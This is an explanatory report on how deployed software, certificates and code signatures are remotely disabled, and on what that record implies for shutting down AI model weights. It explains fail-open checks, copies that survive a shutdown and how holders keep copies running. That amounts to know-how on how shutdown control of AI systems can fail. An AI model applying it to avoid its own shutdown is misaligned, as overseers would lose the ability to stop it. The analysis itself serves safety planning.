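# Remotely disabling deployed software and devices: the historical record and what it implies for shutting down an AI model

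## What does it mean to disable software remotely, and how is success measured?

Remote disabling means using a network to stop a program or device that someone else already has, usually without their help. Software vendors do it to faulty or unlicensed products, app stores do it to malicious apps, and police and courts do it to botnets, groups of infected machines that an attacker controls remotely. A developer or government that judged an AI model too dangerous to leave running would face the same task. The basic unit in all these cases is the copy, which is one installed or stored instance of a program, of a device's built-in software (its firmware) or of an AI model. Each copy can run independently of the others.

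### Four different acts

An announcement that someone has "pulled" or "shut down" software can refer to any of four acts, which have very different effects on existing copies.

- **Stopping new copies from spreading.** An app store takes down a listing, or a court orders a download page offline. Every copy already installed keeps working.
- **Cutting existing copies off from a service they need.** A company closes a login server, or police seize a botnet's control server, the machine from which infected computers take their orders. Revocation, which means declaring a certificate or signature invalid before its expiry date, also belongs here, since the copy loses the standing that other software checks for. The code stays on the machine, along with whatever it can do unaided.
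- **Ordering copies to stop.** A vendor sends an update that switches a feature or a whole device off, or triggers a kill switch, a mechanism built in advance for this purpose. The code usually remains on the disk in a disabled state.
- **Deleting copies.** Someone removes the files themselves. This takes the most access to other people's machines, and it still misses backups and any copy that a user has moved elsewhere.

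European law separates some of these acts. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines "withdrawal" as any measure aiming to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, which corresponds to stopping new copies. "Recall" groups most of the other acts together, covering any measure aiming to return a system to its provider, take it out of service, or disable its use once deployers have it. Because both definitions depend on a measure's aim, a provider could carry out a recall in the legal sense and still leave most copies working.

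### The chain from decision to stopped copy

Stopping existing copies of software depends on several conditions. A person or organization must decide to act and have the authority to do so, which may mean a court order, a contract with users, or possession of the key that signs updates. They also need a disabling channel, which is a route for getting the instruction to a copy, such as an update server, a published list of revoked certificates, or a botnet's own control server. The copy must then receive the instruction and carry it out. Finally, the copy must stay disabled, so the effort fails if someone later restores it, for example by reinstalling it from a backup or pointing it at a different server.

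Without a decision, authority or a channel, no copy is disabled. Receipt, execution and restoration can each vary across copies, so the overall success rate is the product of the shares that succeed at each stage. If 90% of copies receive an order, 90% of those carry it out, and 90% of those stay stopped, about 73% of all copies end up disabled and more than a quarter are still running.

Getting even ordinary updates onto devices is often difficult. *Achieve better patch compliance with Update Connectivity data* (Guyer, 2022) reported Microsoft's finding that a Windows device needs at least two continuous hours of connection, and six hours in total, after an update's release to install it reliably. Half of the Windows 10 devices running versions that Microsoft no longer serviced did not meet that minimum, according to Tom's Guide's *Windows updates need up to 8 hours to reliably install,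 says Microsoft*. After readers complained, Microsoft explained that most updates start and finish in under an hour. The six-hour figure came from studies that included rarely used machines, which often ran on battery and were online for only a few minutes at a time. A simple stop command is far smaller than a Windows update and should need much less time, but a device still cannot receive it while switched off.

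### Fail-open and fail-closed designs

Many programs periodically check whether they may keep running. If the check cannot go through, because the network is down or somebody has blocked it, a fail-open copy keeps running and a fail-closed copy stops. This difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to disable the software, because blocking the check keeps a fail-open copy running.

A shop's card reader is an everyday fail-open device. When a Square payment reader loses contact with the internet or Square's servers, it can go on accepting cards, store the payments and submit them after it reconnects. Square's *Process offline payments* warns sellers that they bear the loss if a card turns out to be expired or is declined. The reader is skipping a check on the customer's card rather than on its own licence, but the design choice is the same. Sellers evidently prefer a few bad payments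 to being unable to take cards, and in April 2026 Square turned the feature on for everyone who had not opted out.

Microsoft's office programs are fail-closed. A computer with a subscription to Word or Excel contacts a licensing service every day, or whenever its user signs in. If it stays offline for more than 30 days, the programs enter what Microsoft calls reduced functionality mode, where users can view and print documents but cannot edit or create them. The same thing happens when an employer removes a worker's licence. The disabled programs remain installed, and they work fully again once a licensed computer reconnects, though the user sometimes has to sign in again.

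In practice both designs come with a time limit. Some Square readers stop taking offline payments after 24 hours without a connection, so they are fail-open for a day and fail-closed after that. The office programs keep working for a month on a disconnected computer, so a worker who has lost their licence could use them for that month by staying offline. The length of the grace period is a commercial decision. Spotify also allows 30 days before a subscriber's downloaded music lapses, and Spotify's *Listen offline* gives the reason as collecting the play data used to pay artists. Microsoft later added a longer allowance for customers whose employees work offline for months at a time. Each extension makes the product more dependable for honest users, but it also lengthens the time a copy can keep working after its permission is revoked.

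The difference between fail-open and fail-closed designs matters most when the holder of a copy wants to keep it running. Blocking the check is enough to keep a fail-open copy running, but a fail-closed copy eventually stops unless the holder finds and removes the check itself. That takes more skill, though one person who manages it can pass the altered copy to everyone else.

### Speed, reach and completeness

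Four measures describe how well a remote shutdown worked. Reach is the share of copies that receive the instruction. Completeness is the share of all copies that have stopped by a stated time. Survivors are the copies that still work, or that someone could make work again. Speed is given as two numbers, the time until half the copies have stopped and the time until nearly all have (95% or 99%, say), because the two can differ greatly. Machines that are always on and connected respond first, and devices that people seldom use respond last and can take weeks.

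The malware Torpig illustrates how long the slowest machines can take to make contact. Infected machines contacted its control server every twenty minutes, about as often as a defender could hope for. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2009), in *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, impersonated that server for ten days and logged each machine's first contact. Just over three quarters of the machines they saw had appeared within 48 hours. The rest appeared over the following eight days, although some of these may have been new infections. An order sent through that server could not have reached most of these later machines before they made contact.

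Completeness keeps rising as late devices connect, so a percentage means little without a date. Microsoft, for example, aims to have a security update on 95% of its own staff's computers within 30 days of its release. That is a demanding standard for patching a company's laptops, but whether 95% would be enough to count as a shutdown depends on what the other 5% can do.

### A worked example

Suppose a program has 1,000,000 copies and its maker sends all of them a command to stop. The command reaches 95% of them, or 950,000, and 99% of those, or 940,500, stop. Of the 59,500 still running, 50,000 never received the command and 9,500 received it but did not stop.

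If the program is a faulty thermostat controller, this is a good result. Completeness is about 94%, the number of remaining copies will fall as people replace their thermostats, and the maker can send the order again next week.

Now suppose that the survivors can multiply, as a computer worm does, and that their number doubles every week. The 59,500 survivors become 952,000 after four weeks and pass the original million about half a day later. In general, if a fraction *s* of the copies survives, full recovery takes log₂(1/*s*) doublings, which is 4.07 for 5.95%. Recovery time therefore grows slowly as *s* shrinks. Raising completeness from 94% to 99.9% would cut the survivors from 59,500 to 1,000 but would delay full recovery only from about four weeks to about ten.

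The arithmetic is crude, since real growth slows as uninfected machines run out and defenders would act before a month had passed. Repeating the order helps, but more with some survivors than with others. Many of the 50,000 copies that missed it were probably offline and may receive it next time. The 9,500 that kept running despite it will probably do so again, as will any copies made from them. If the maker eventually stopped all the others and only those 9,500 kept doubling, they would reach a million in a little under seven weeks, and the order would work on none of them.

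### Why the total is often unknown

The example began with a known total of 1,000,000 copies. Real efforts rarely have one, and without it nobody can calculate completeness.

Vendors mostly count the devices that report to them. On Google's app store, an "active device" is one that has checked in at least once in the past 30 days, according to Google's *Understanding recent changes to report metrics*. An earlier count included devices last active several months before, according to Google's *Why did my "Daily installs" go down?*, so an app's reported installed base could shrink without anybody uninstalling it. Guyer suggests that organisations consider leaving poorly connected machines out of their success figures, because no change of policy will update them until they spend more time online. That is sensible for an administrator looking for fixable faults, but it is the wrong way to judge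 a shutdown, because it excludes the copies that the order is least likely to reach. In the worked example, if the 50,000 unreached copies had never reported in, the maker would see 950,000 devices, of which 940,500 had stopped, and would announce 99% completeness when the true figure was 94%.

Defenders against a botnet have no equivalent of a customer list to show which machines are infected. They usually use a sinkhole, a server that receives the connections that infected machines try to make to the botnet's operators. A sinkhole most readily records internet addresses. Stone-Gross and colleagues could check how accurate address counts are, because each Torpig infection also sent an identifier derived mainly from the machine's hard disk. Over ten days they counted 1,247,642 addresses but only 182,800 infected machines, so counting addresses overstated the total nearly sevenfold. Internet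 providers reassign addresses to home users, so one computer can appear under many addresses.

Counting addresses can also undercount machines, since all the machines in an office may share one address. In *One Botnet to Rule Them All*, Rajab and colleagues (2007) counted 1,153,371 bots by user name across the botnets they tracked, but only 426,279 by address. Neither figure was corrected for machines that belonged to several botnets at once. Both errors occurred in one network described in Bitsight's *Infection counters & measurement techniques*, where 176 infected devices appeared as 256 addresses over a day, while each address carried traffic for between 4 and 14 devices. Analysts can correct such counts, but the corrections depend on how the particular malware behaves.

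Even a perfect count depends on which machines it is meant to include. About 49,000 Torpig machines were online at any one time, roughly a quarter of the 182,800 seen over the ten days. Stopping every machine online at noon could therefore count as total success for that moment and still miss most of the botnet. A count of connections also leaves out copies in backups or on unplugged disks, because those copies don't connect to anything.

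### Model weights, hosted models and open-weight models

For an AI model, the unit to count and stop is a copy of its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

With a hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, anyone can download the weights. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* describes openness as a spectrum, but for disabling a model the main question is who holds the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that the host of a closed model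 can roll out a fix to all its users at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt an update. It adds that once the public can download the weights, there is no way to roll back every copy.

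## What happens when website certificates are revoked?

Browsers check a certificate whenever they open a secure connection to a website, and anyone can scan the internet to see which certificates servers present. Researchers have therefore measured revocation in unusual detail. Revoking a certificate does not remove it from the server, so revocation works only if browsers detect it and stop accepting the certificate.

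### From issue to revocation

A certificate ties a website's name to a public key, one of a matched pair of keys used in encryption. The site keeps the other, the private key, secret. The certificate is public, so anyone who steals the private key can impersonate the site.

To get a certificate, a site's owner sends the public key to a certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust to vouch for names. The owner also proves control of the domain, for example by posting on the site a value that the authority has chosen. The authority then signs the certificate. When someone visits the site, the browser follows a chain of signatures from the site's certificate back to a root certificate that came with the browser or operating system.

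If a thief gets a website's private key, the certificate keeps working until it expires unless three parties act. The owner has to ask the certificate authority to revoke it, ideally after installing a replacement with a new key. The authority has to publish the revocation, either in a signed list of revoked serial numbers or through a service that answers queries about individual certificates. The visitor's browser has to download the list or send the query, and refuse the connection if the certificate has been revoked.

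### Why browsers treated silence as permission

Most browsers have been fail-open, meaning they loaded a site even when a query about its certificate got no answer. Adam Langley, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, explained why on his blog, ImperialViolet, in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012). Hotel wifi often requires guests to log in on a secure page while blocking every other site, including the authority's query service, so a fail-closed browser could not open the login page. Authorities' servers also break down, and Langley thought it bad engineering to let one failure make so many websites unreachable. In *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), he added that fail-closed browsers would give attackers a reason to flood the query services with traffic, since knocking one offline would block access to many sites.

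A fail-open check fails against the people it is meant to stop. To use a stolen certificate, an attacker must first intercept the victim's traffic, and someone who can do that can usually also block the query. Langley compared the check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. An attacker close to the website's server might be unable to block the query, but could send the browser an old answer saying that the certificate was good, because these answers stayed valid for several days. Langley thought the argument was weaker for signed programs, because they can reach a victim by email without interception.

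Liu, Tome and colleagues disputed this in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (2015). They argued that refusing unverified certificates would warn users of a real risk and put pressure on authorities with unreliable servers. Ordinary content-delivery networks could also distribute the authorities' answers, they said, which would make a single outage less damaging. But they conceded that a strict browser looks broken to a user when a lax one loads the same page. That gave browser makers a commercial reason to stay fail-open, regardless of the security argument.

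### Heartbleed: who revoked when they should have?

On 7 April 2014, a bug called Heartbleed became public. It was in OpenSSL, which many web servers use for encryption. Anyone on the internet could use the bug to read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, as often as they liked, without leaving a trace in the server's logs. That memory could include the server's private key. No operator of an affected server could rule out that the key had been stolen, so all of them were supposed to fix the software, replace the certificate using a new key, and revoke the old certificate.

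Heartbleed let outsiders tell which certificates ought to be revoked, which they can rarely do. In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues extracted 628,692 valid certificates belonging to the million most popular sites from 28 roughly weekly scans of the internet between October 2013 and April 2014. To identify servers that had been vulnerable but were now fixed, they checked which optional features each server supported, which revealed whether it was running an OpenSSL version that had the faulty feature. The method identified 98.1% of 8,651 servers that another team had already confirmed as vulnerable.

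Researchers found 107,712 certificates that the Heartbleed bug had made vulnerable. Three weeks after the bug was disclosed, operators had not replaced 73.3% of them and had not revoked over 87%. Yet most operators had fixed the software, since only about a tenth of the affected certificates were on servers that still had the bug. Even operators who replaced a certificate because of Heartbleed left the old one unrevoked 60% of the time. About 4% of these replacements reused the old key, which made them pointless.

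Zhang and colleagues found that authorities had signed 95% of revocation lists within the previous 24 hours, so their systems could have added new entries every day and were not what slowed revocation. Revocations also dropped each weekend, which suggests that people at the websites or the authorities caused the delay.

The researchers fitted a curve to the share of vulnerable certificates not yet revoked after *x* days: 0.179*e*^(−0.073*x*) + 0.830. The first term halves about every nine and a half days. The second is constant, so if the trend had continued, about 83% of the certificates would never have been revoked. Three weeks of data cannot establish a permanent floor, but later scans also suggest one. Liu and colleagues found that owners soon returned to their old rate of revocation, although many vulnerable certificates remained.

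### Which browsers noticed?

Liu and colleagues extended the record to 74 scans, ending in March 2015, and tracked the revocation status of about 5 million valid certificates. More than 8% of the unexpired certificates had been revoked, up from just over 1% before Heartbleed, which accounted for most of the revocations. Servers had stopped presenting most of the revoked certificates, and fewer than 1% of the certificates still in use had been revoked. But a thief can still use a certificate that its owner has retired, so the 8% figure is a better measure of how much depended on browsers checking for revocation.

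To see whether they did, the team created 244 combinations of certificates and revocation settings and tried them on 30 pairings of browser and operating system. With default settings, no browser both checked every certificate and refused to connect when it could not get a certificate's status. Internet Explorer 11 came closest, because it rejected a website's own certificate if its status was unavailable. For ordinary certificates, Firefox checked the status of the website's own certificate but not of the intermediate certificates above it. On Apple computers, Chrome ran online checks only for a more expensive class of certificate that requires stricter proof of identity.

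None of the phone browsers tested checked whether certificates had been revoked. On Android, both Chrome and the built-in browser requested a recent statement of the certificate's status from the website's server, but ignored it and connected even when it listed the certificate as revoked. In this case the instruction reached the device but the device did not act on it, so a better delivery channel would not have helped.

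### When the authority holds back

The certificate authority controls the revocation list and can add millions of entries without asking the website owners. In two large incidents, it chose not to revoke the certificates on time because doing so would have broken sites that people were using.

On 29 February 2020, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, discovered a fault in its checks. A domain owner can publish a record naming the authorities that may issue certificates for the domain. When a request covered several domains that needed rechecking, Let's Encrypt's software checked one domain's record several times and skipped the others. According to Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020), staff confirmed the fault at 03:08 UTC, stopped issuing certificates two minutes later, and had a fix in place by 05:22.

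Dealing with existing certificates took three months. The fault affected 3,048,289 of them, and industry rules required Let's Encrypt to revoke them all by 5 March. It revoked 1,711,396 (56%), almost all of which had already been replaced or were not in use. It did not revoke the other 1,336,893. *Let's Encrypt: Incomplete revocation for CAA rechecking bug* (jaas, 2020), the organisation's public incident log, gives the reasoning. Visitors to sites with revoked certificates would see a warning and search for a way around it, and the top search result at the time explained how to switch off revocation checks in Firefox. Few would switch the checks on again, so enforcing these revocations could make later ones less effective.

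Let's Encrypt then checked twice a week for certificates that owners had replaced, and revoked those. It also projected in its log how many would have remained if it had waited for them to expire.

| Date in 2020 | Neither revoked nor expired | Share of the original total | Projected from expiry alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 March | 1,336,893 | 43.9% | – |
| 27 March | 685,234 | 22.5% | 870,074 |
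| 27 April | 327,352 | 10.7% | 604,812 |
| 4 May | 124,940 | 4.1% | 532,821 |
| 26 May | 18,111 | 0.6% | 145,672 |
| 29 May | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Completeness passed 50% within five days but took about nine weeks to reach 95%. It reached 100% only because all Let's Encrypt certificates expired within 90 days.

In July 2024, industry rules gave DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority, a tighter deadline of 24 hours to revoke certificates. DigiCert sometimes confirms that a customer controls a domain by having the customer add a random value to the domain's settings, and it had left out an underscore that should have come before the value. DigiCert said in its first report that it did not expect to delay the revocations.

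*DigiCert: Delayed revocation of 1910322* (Rowley, 2024) gives the timeline. DigiCert filed its first report at 02:17 UTC on 29 July but did not have a list of the affected certificates until 22:36, partly because the team with access to the data was not readily available. It started the 24-hour revocation period only then, when it emailed its customers. One customer, Alegeus, a financial technology company serving the healthcare sector, asked a court to block the revocation. The court granted a temporary order the next day, less than four hours before the deadline. DigiCert had also been hearing from customers and browser makers about the risk to critical infrastructure, and within about an hour of the order it postponed the revocations by up to five days.

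The postponement was meant for customers in exceptional circumstances. But once DigiCert had made one exception, so many customers claimed to qualify that its staff could not sort through the requests and gave up on 1 August. DigiCert missed the 24-hour deadline for all 83,267 certificates and finished revoking them on 3 August, just under five days after sending the emails. Some customers had mistaken the email for a phishing attempt. Most customers did not use software that replaces certificates automatically, and some of those that did still could not replace theirs in a day.

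One commenter on the report argued that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates first and told customers afterwards. That would have left no time for a court order, but would have cut off working services without warning. The browser makers did not force revocation either. Chrome's representatives told DigiCert that they could not grant exceptions to the rules, but that a delay would not by itself lead to enforcement. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had likewise left the decision to Let's Encrypt in 2020.

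The danger was small in both cases. Let's Encrypt knew of only 445 certificates whose domains had a record forbidding it to issue them, and it revoked those by the deadline. A certificate authority might well accept far more disruption if criminals were using the certificates, so these incidents show how much disruption matters to authorities when the danger is small.

### DigiNotar: removing a whole authority

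In a serious case in the summer of 2011, intruders broke into the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued 531 fraudulent certificates for 344 domain names, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. DigiNotar found and revoked some of them without telling the browser makers, but it missed one that was valid for Google's sites. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, concluded that an attacker had used this certificate for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran.

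Many of those users' browsers did check whether the certificate had been revoked. DigiNotar's query service received checks on it from about 300,000 internet addresses between 4 August and 29 August, when the certificate was revoked, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. The checking system worked, but the certificate was not on the revoked list until that day, so the service had no basis for a warning.

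Revoking the fraudulent certificates one at a time was no longer enough because parts of DigiNotar's logs had been deleted, and it did not know everything the intruders had issued. The browser makers withdrew trust from DigiNotar itself, which would stop even certificates that nobody had discovered. The Google certificate became public on 28 August, and late on 30 August, Pacific time, Mozilla released a desktop Firefox update that users still had to install (Mozilla's first notice of the attack, 2011). The update deleted DigiNotar's root certificate, but that did not stop a certificate that another authority had also vouched for. On 6 September, Mozilla fixed this with a new version that listed DigiNotar's certificates as explicitly distrusted (Mozilla, 2011).

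The removal also hit legitimate certificates, including those that DigiNotar issued for the Dutch government. Mozilla at first exempted these at the government's request, according to a Mozilla post quoted on Launchpad, a software development site, but the government changed its position after auditing DigiNotar. The removal disrupted online government services and effectively put DigiNotar out of business. Mozilla called it a last resort in its *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up*. The removal was faster and more thorough than ordinary revocation, partly because a few browser makers could act without waiting for thousands of website owners, and partly because they accepted the damage.

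### Sending the list to the browser

Browser makers could use the same update channel for individual revocations. In 2012 Google began building a list of important ones and sending it to Chrome, which could apply it without restarting. The list can arrive before an attack, whereas a query has to get through during one. Langley noted on ImperialViolet that an attacker would have to block Chrome's updates continuously from the day of a revocation to stop it from reaching Chrome.

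Google capped Chrome's list of revoked certificates at 250 kilobytes, and Liu and colleagues found that it contained only 0.35% of the 11.5 million revocations they had collected. Over 90% of the revocations that did make the list appeared there within two days. Coverage was better for the million most popular sites, at 3.9%. Three weeks after Heartbleed, owners had revoked about 13% of the vulnerable certificates. If Chrome's list included 3.9% of those revocations, a rough estimate is that it would have blocked about 0.5% of the vulnerable certificates.

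Langley had hoped to send only the revocations that mattered for security, but that required certificate authorities to label them properly, and they did not. Zhang and colleagues found that even among revocations that followed Heartbleed, only 1.18% gave a compromised key as the reason. Google also dropped some revocations from Chrome's list before the certificates expired, typically with 187 days left. Halim, Danielsson and colleagues followed 36 million certificates for 120 days each and found several instances in which the authorities' own records changed a certificate's status from "revoked" back to "good" before it expired.

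Mozilla's *CRLite* describes a system that gives Firefox an encoded record of every revoked certificate found in public certificate logs. Chrome's list, by comparison, held about 35,000 of 4 million revocations, or roughly 1%. Firefox has used CRLite for all desktop users since version 137 in 2025. Downloading the authorities' lists in full would take 300 megabytes, while CRLite needs an average of 300 kilobytes a day and updates every 12 hours. It stores the revocations in filters, which are compact tables for testing whether an item belongs to a set. A simple filter never misses a revoked certificate but sometimes flags a valid one. Since the public logs show which certificates exist, Mozilla can find those errors in advance and add a second filter to correct them. CRLite reached Android phones with Firefox 145, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025).

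CRLite largely solves the problem of delivering revocations to Firefox users, although a copy of Firefox that stops receiving updates will miss new ones. CRLite cannot help when a certificate's owner never asks for a revocation or the certificate authority decides against one.

The query services are closing. An industry vote in August 2023 made them optional, and Let's Encrypt switched its own off on 6 August 2025. That service had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak earlier that year (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). Let's Encrypt shut it down mainly to protect privacy, because each query told the authority which site a person at a particular internet address was visiting. Let's Encrypt also withdrew an option that let a website tell browsers to reject its certificate unless the server supplied a fresh statement of its status. This option was the web's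 nearest equivalent to fail-closed revocation, but only a very small percentage of subscribers used it, according to Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*.

### Does expiry work better?

The other response has been to let certificates expire sooner. Langley suggested in 2014 that revocation would be automatic if certificates lasted only days. A browser can read the expiry date in the certificate, so it doesn't need a separate message that an attacker could block. A short-lived certificate also stops working unless somebody renews it, so nobody has to act to disable it.

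In 2025 a certificate could last up to 398 days. Industry rules will cut the maximum to 47 days from 15 March 2029. Let's Encrypt still issues 90-day certificates by default, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, but anyone can choose six-day certificates instead. Since May 2026 it has also offered 45-day certificates. The default will fall to 64 days on 10 February 2027 and to 45 days on 16 February 2028, according to its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*.

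Long certificate lifetimes prolonged the risk from Heartbleed. Zhang and colleagues found that 20% of the vulnerable certificates that owners had replaced but not revoked would stay valid for at least two more years, and some until 2020. If certificate lifetimes had been limited to 90 days, all of these certificates would have expired by early July 2014.

Shorter certificate lifetimes also leave less time to fix a failed renewal. Let's Encrypt recommends renewing about two-thirds of the way through a certificate's life, which leaves the last third to fix any problem before the site stops working. If owners follow this schedule and a thief steals a key at a random moment, the certificate in use will on average have two-thirds of its life left.

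| Certificate lifetime | Renewals a year | Average time left after a theft | Time to fix a failed renewal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 days | 6 | 60 days | 30 days |
| 45 days | 12 | 30 days | 15 days |
| 6 days | 91 | 4 days | 2 days |

A six-day certificate expires about as quickly as revocation took effect through the old query services, whose answers stayed valid for several days. Expiry after 45 days is much slower than CRLite's 12-hour updates. Expiry alone would also have been slower for Let's Encrypt in 2020, leaving 604,812 certificates working by 27 April, nearly twice as many as remained with both expiry and revocation. Expiry does eventually disable the certificates that revocation misses, but it is slow enough that certificates lasting several weeks still need revocation.

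Short certificate lifetimes burden honest website owners. When a renewal fails, visitors get a warning even though nobody has stolen anything. Let's Encrypt cautions that software set to renew every 60 days will be too late for a 45-day certificate. It advises against renewing by hand and tells owners to set up an alert for missed renewals. DigiCert's experience suggests that many large organisations are poorly prepared for this. Short lifetimes also partly restore the dependence on the authority's servers that led browsers to fail open. With six-day certificates, an outage at the authority lasting more than two days would start to take websites down. A fail-closed query service would have taken them down much sooner, so expiry at least allows some time for repairs.

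Expiry also fails if an attacker can get a new certificate. Langley pointed out that an attacker who controls a website can pass an authority's ownership test, and can try another authority if the first one refuses. A thief who has only the private key may not need to pass the test, because if the owner renews with the same key, the new certificate also works for the thief. Before Heartbleed, up to 53% of replacement certificates reused the old key, according to Zhang and colleagues.

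## Does revoking a signature stop a program from running?

Software publishers sign programs with certificates much like those websites use, and a certificate authority can revoke them in much the same way. A browser that rejects a website's certificate cuts the visitor off from a remote server. But a program is already on the user's disk, so rejecting its signature stops it only if the operating system refuses to run programs without a valid one. iPhones refuse, but Windows normally just shows a warning.

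### How an operating system checks a signature

To sign a program, the publisher computes a hash of the file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does), signs the hash with its private key, and packages the signature and certificate with the program. On the user's machine, the operating system recomputes the hash, compares it with the signed one, and checks the certificate's chain of signatures as a browser would. It may do this when the user installs the program, each time the program launches, or at intervals. The device's firmware can run the same check at startup on the software that loads the operating system.

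According to Kim, Kwon and colleagues' *The Broken Shield* (2018), Windows treats a program with a revoked certificate as unsigned and warns that it comes from an unknown publisher, but the user can accept the warning and run it anyway. If Windows cannot check whether the certificate has been revoked, it runs the program as if it had not been, although under industry rules such a program should count as unsigned. Browser makers made the same fail-open choice for a similar reason, since computers are often offline.

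Criminals still pay for valid signatures because they help malware get past Windows' permission prompts and some antivirus programs. Kim and colleagues cite black-market prices of $350 to $1,000 for an ordinary certificate. But many attackers manage without a valid signature. For *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.33 million malware files that carried some kind of signature, and found that in about 1.09 million the signature was malformed or did not match the file. Attackers often copy such signatures from other software. Windows would normally have warned about these files from the start, so revoking a certificate would have made no difference.

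### What a timestamp changes

People often keep programs for longer than the publisher's certificate lasts. To save publishers from signing and distributing everything again, Windows accepts a timestamp, which is a signed statement from a separate authority of when the program was signed. If the certificate was valid at that time, the signature stays valid indefinitely after the certificate expires. A stolen website certificate eventually expires and stops working even if nobody revokes it, but expiry doesn't invalidate the signature on malware that was timestamped while the certificate was valid.

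Timestamps also make revocation harder, because the certificate authority has to choose the date from which a revocation takes effect, and signatures timestamped before that date remain valid. Suppose a thief steals a publisher's key and signs one piece of malware in March and another in May. If the authority knows only about the May malware and dates the revocation from 1 May, the March malware's signature remains valid.

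The authority can avoid this by backdating the revocation to the day it issued the certificate, which is called a "hard revocation". This invalidates all the malware signed with the certificate, but also every legitimate program the publisher signed with it. Kotzias, Matic and colleagues (2015) proposed hard revocations after finding that signatures on timestamped malware could remain valid after the certificate was revoked. Hard revocations can do honest publishers a lot of harm, since Zhao and colleagues observed that 78% of stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless programs after the theft.

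### How well has revocation worked on Windows?

Kim and colleagues assembled 145,582 code-signing certificates, mostly from files held by the security company Symantec, because researchers can't scan the internet for signed programs as they do for website certificates. Revocation lists give the date a revocation takes effect but not the day the authority published it, so the team downloaded 215 lists every day from April to September 2017 and recorded each new entry.

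They found 2,617 new revocations and could date the first detection of malware signed with the certificate for 254 of them. The median delay between detection and revocation was 38 days, but a minority took years, the longest 1,553 days, which raised the average to 171.4 days. Industry rules gave certificate authorities seven days to revoke a certificate after someone alerted them, unless its owner had a good reason for delay. These figures leave out certificates that were never revoked, so they understate how long malware kept its signatures.

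The delay arises partly because nobody sees most of the abuse. The team estimated its extent with a method that ecologists use to count wild animals. If two independent samples contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ certificates and have *p* in common, the total is roughly *n*₁*n*₂/*p*. They applied this to certificates seen by Symantec and by VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files through dozens of antivirus engines. In most weeks the estimate was between 1,004 and 1,786 unrevoked certificates used to sign malware, on average 2.74 times as many as the two sources had seen. The true number was probably higher, because security companies share their finds, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

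Certificate authorities also set some revocation dates too late. Kim and colleagues examined 891 revocations that were not hard and found 45 that took effect only after someone had signed malware with the certificate. As a result, the signatures on 250 known malware files remained valid, and users who opened the files saw no warning about the revocation. (The paper's opening summary gives 62 certificates and 402 files.) In the worst case, the date was 1,019 days too late.

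Other failures had the same effect on users. The researchers found 788 certificates that contained no address for checking revocation, and 13 revocation lists that were never reachable during the study. For 19 certificates, the authority's list marked them as revoked while its query service returned "good". Windows checks the query service first and skips the list if the result is good, so it accepted malware signed with certificates that the authority had already revoked.

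Revocation did no better in a more recent study. Authorities had revoked only 17.6% of the 11,797 certificates that Zhao and colleagues linked to malware. Among 1,354 revoked certificates with timestamped malware, 23.8% had a revocation date that was too late. This rate is not directly comparable to the 5% that Kim and colleagues found earlier, because they included revoked certificates with no known malware. Zhao and colleagues also ran Microsoft's verification tool, with revocation checks on, over 228,206 malware files signed with certificates from publicly trusted authorities. The tool accepted 91,346 (40%).

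Some of these certificates can no longer be revoked. Windows expects a revocation list to be signed with the key of the intermediate certificate that issued the certificate being revoked. Once the intermediate certificate expires, the authority may have to destroy that key, and it can then publish no new revocations under it. The timestamp still keeps the malware's signature valid. Zhao and colleagues call these "ghost certificates" and found that 3,789 of the 9,725 unrevoked certificates in their data (39%) met the conditions. One large authority confirmed to them that an expired intermediate certificate prevented it from revoking a certificate they had reported. Windows can still block a malicious file by other means, but in one case the researchers tested, it blocked one file and accepted others signed with the same certificate.

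### Apple and Facebook's internal apps

Revoking a signature can do more when the device refuses to run anything without an accepted one, as Apple showed in January 2019 when it revoked Facebook's enterprise certificate. Apple gives companies these certificates so they can put their own apps on employees' iPhones without going through the App Store. Facebook had used its certificate to distribute a research app to paid members of the public, some as young as 13. Engadget (2019) reported that participants gave Facebook full access to their phones' web activity in return for $20 a month in gift cards.

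After Apple revoked Facebook's certificate, employees came to work on 30 January to find that their internal apps for arranging transport, testing unreleased software and ordering lunch had all stopped working, according to TidBITS' *Apple Shuts Down Facebook’s Internal Apps Due to Flagrant Policy Violations* (2019). The apps were still on the phones but would not open, and Gruber (2019) noted that employees who wanted Facebook's products had to download the public versions from the App Store. Facebook announced the next day that Apple had restored the certificate and that it was getting the apps running again. Apple blocked and restored Google's internal apps the same week over a similar breach, according to *Apple Makes Nice With Google and Facebook* (Meyer, 2019).

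The revocation worked because only Apple could authorize Facebook's internal apps to run on unmodified iPhones. By contrast, an attacker on Windows who loses one certificate can buy another, and Zhao and colleagues describe one who obtained 16 more from the authority that had just revoked two. iPhones also checked certificates after installation, often enough that apps already in use failed within about a day of the revocation. If they had checked only at installation, Apple could have blocked new copies but not existing ones.

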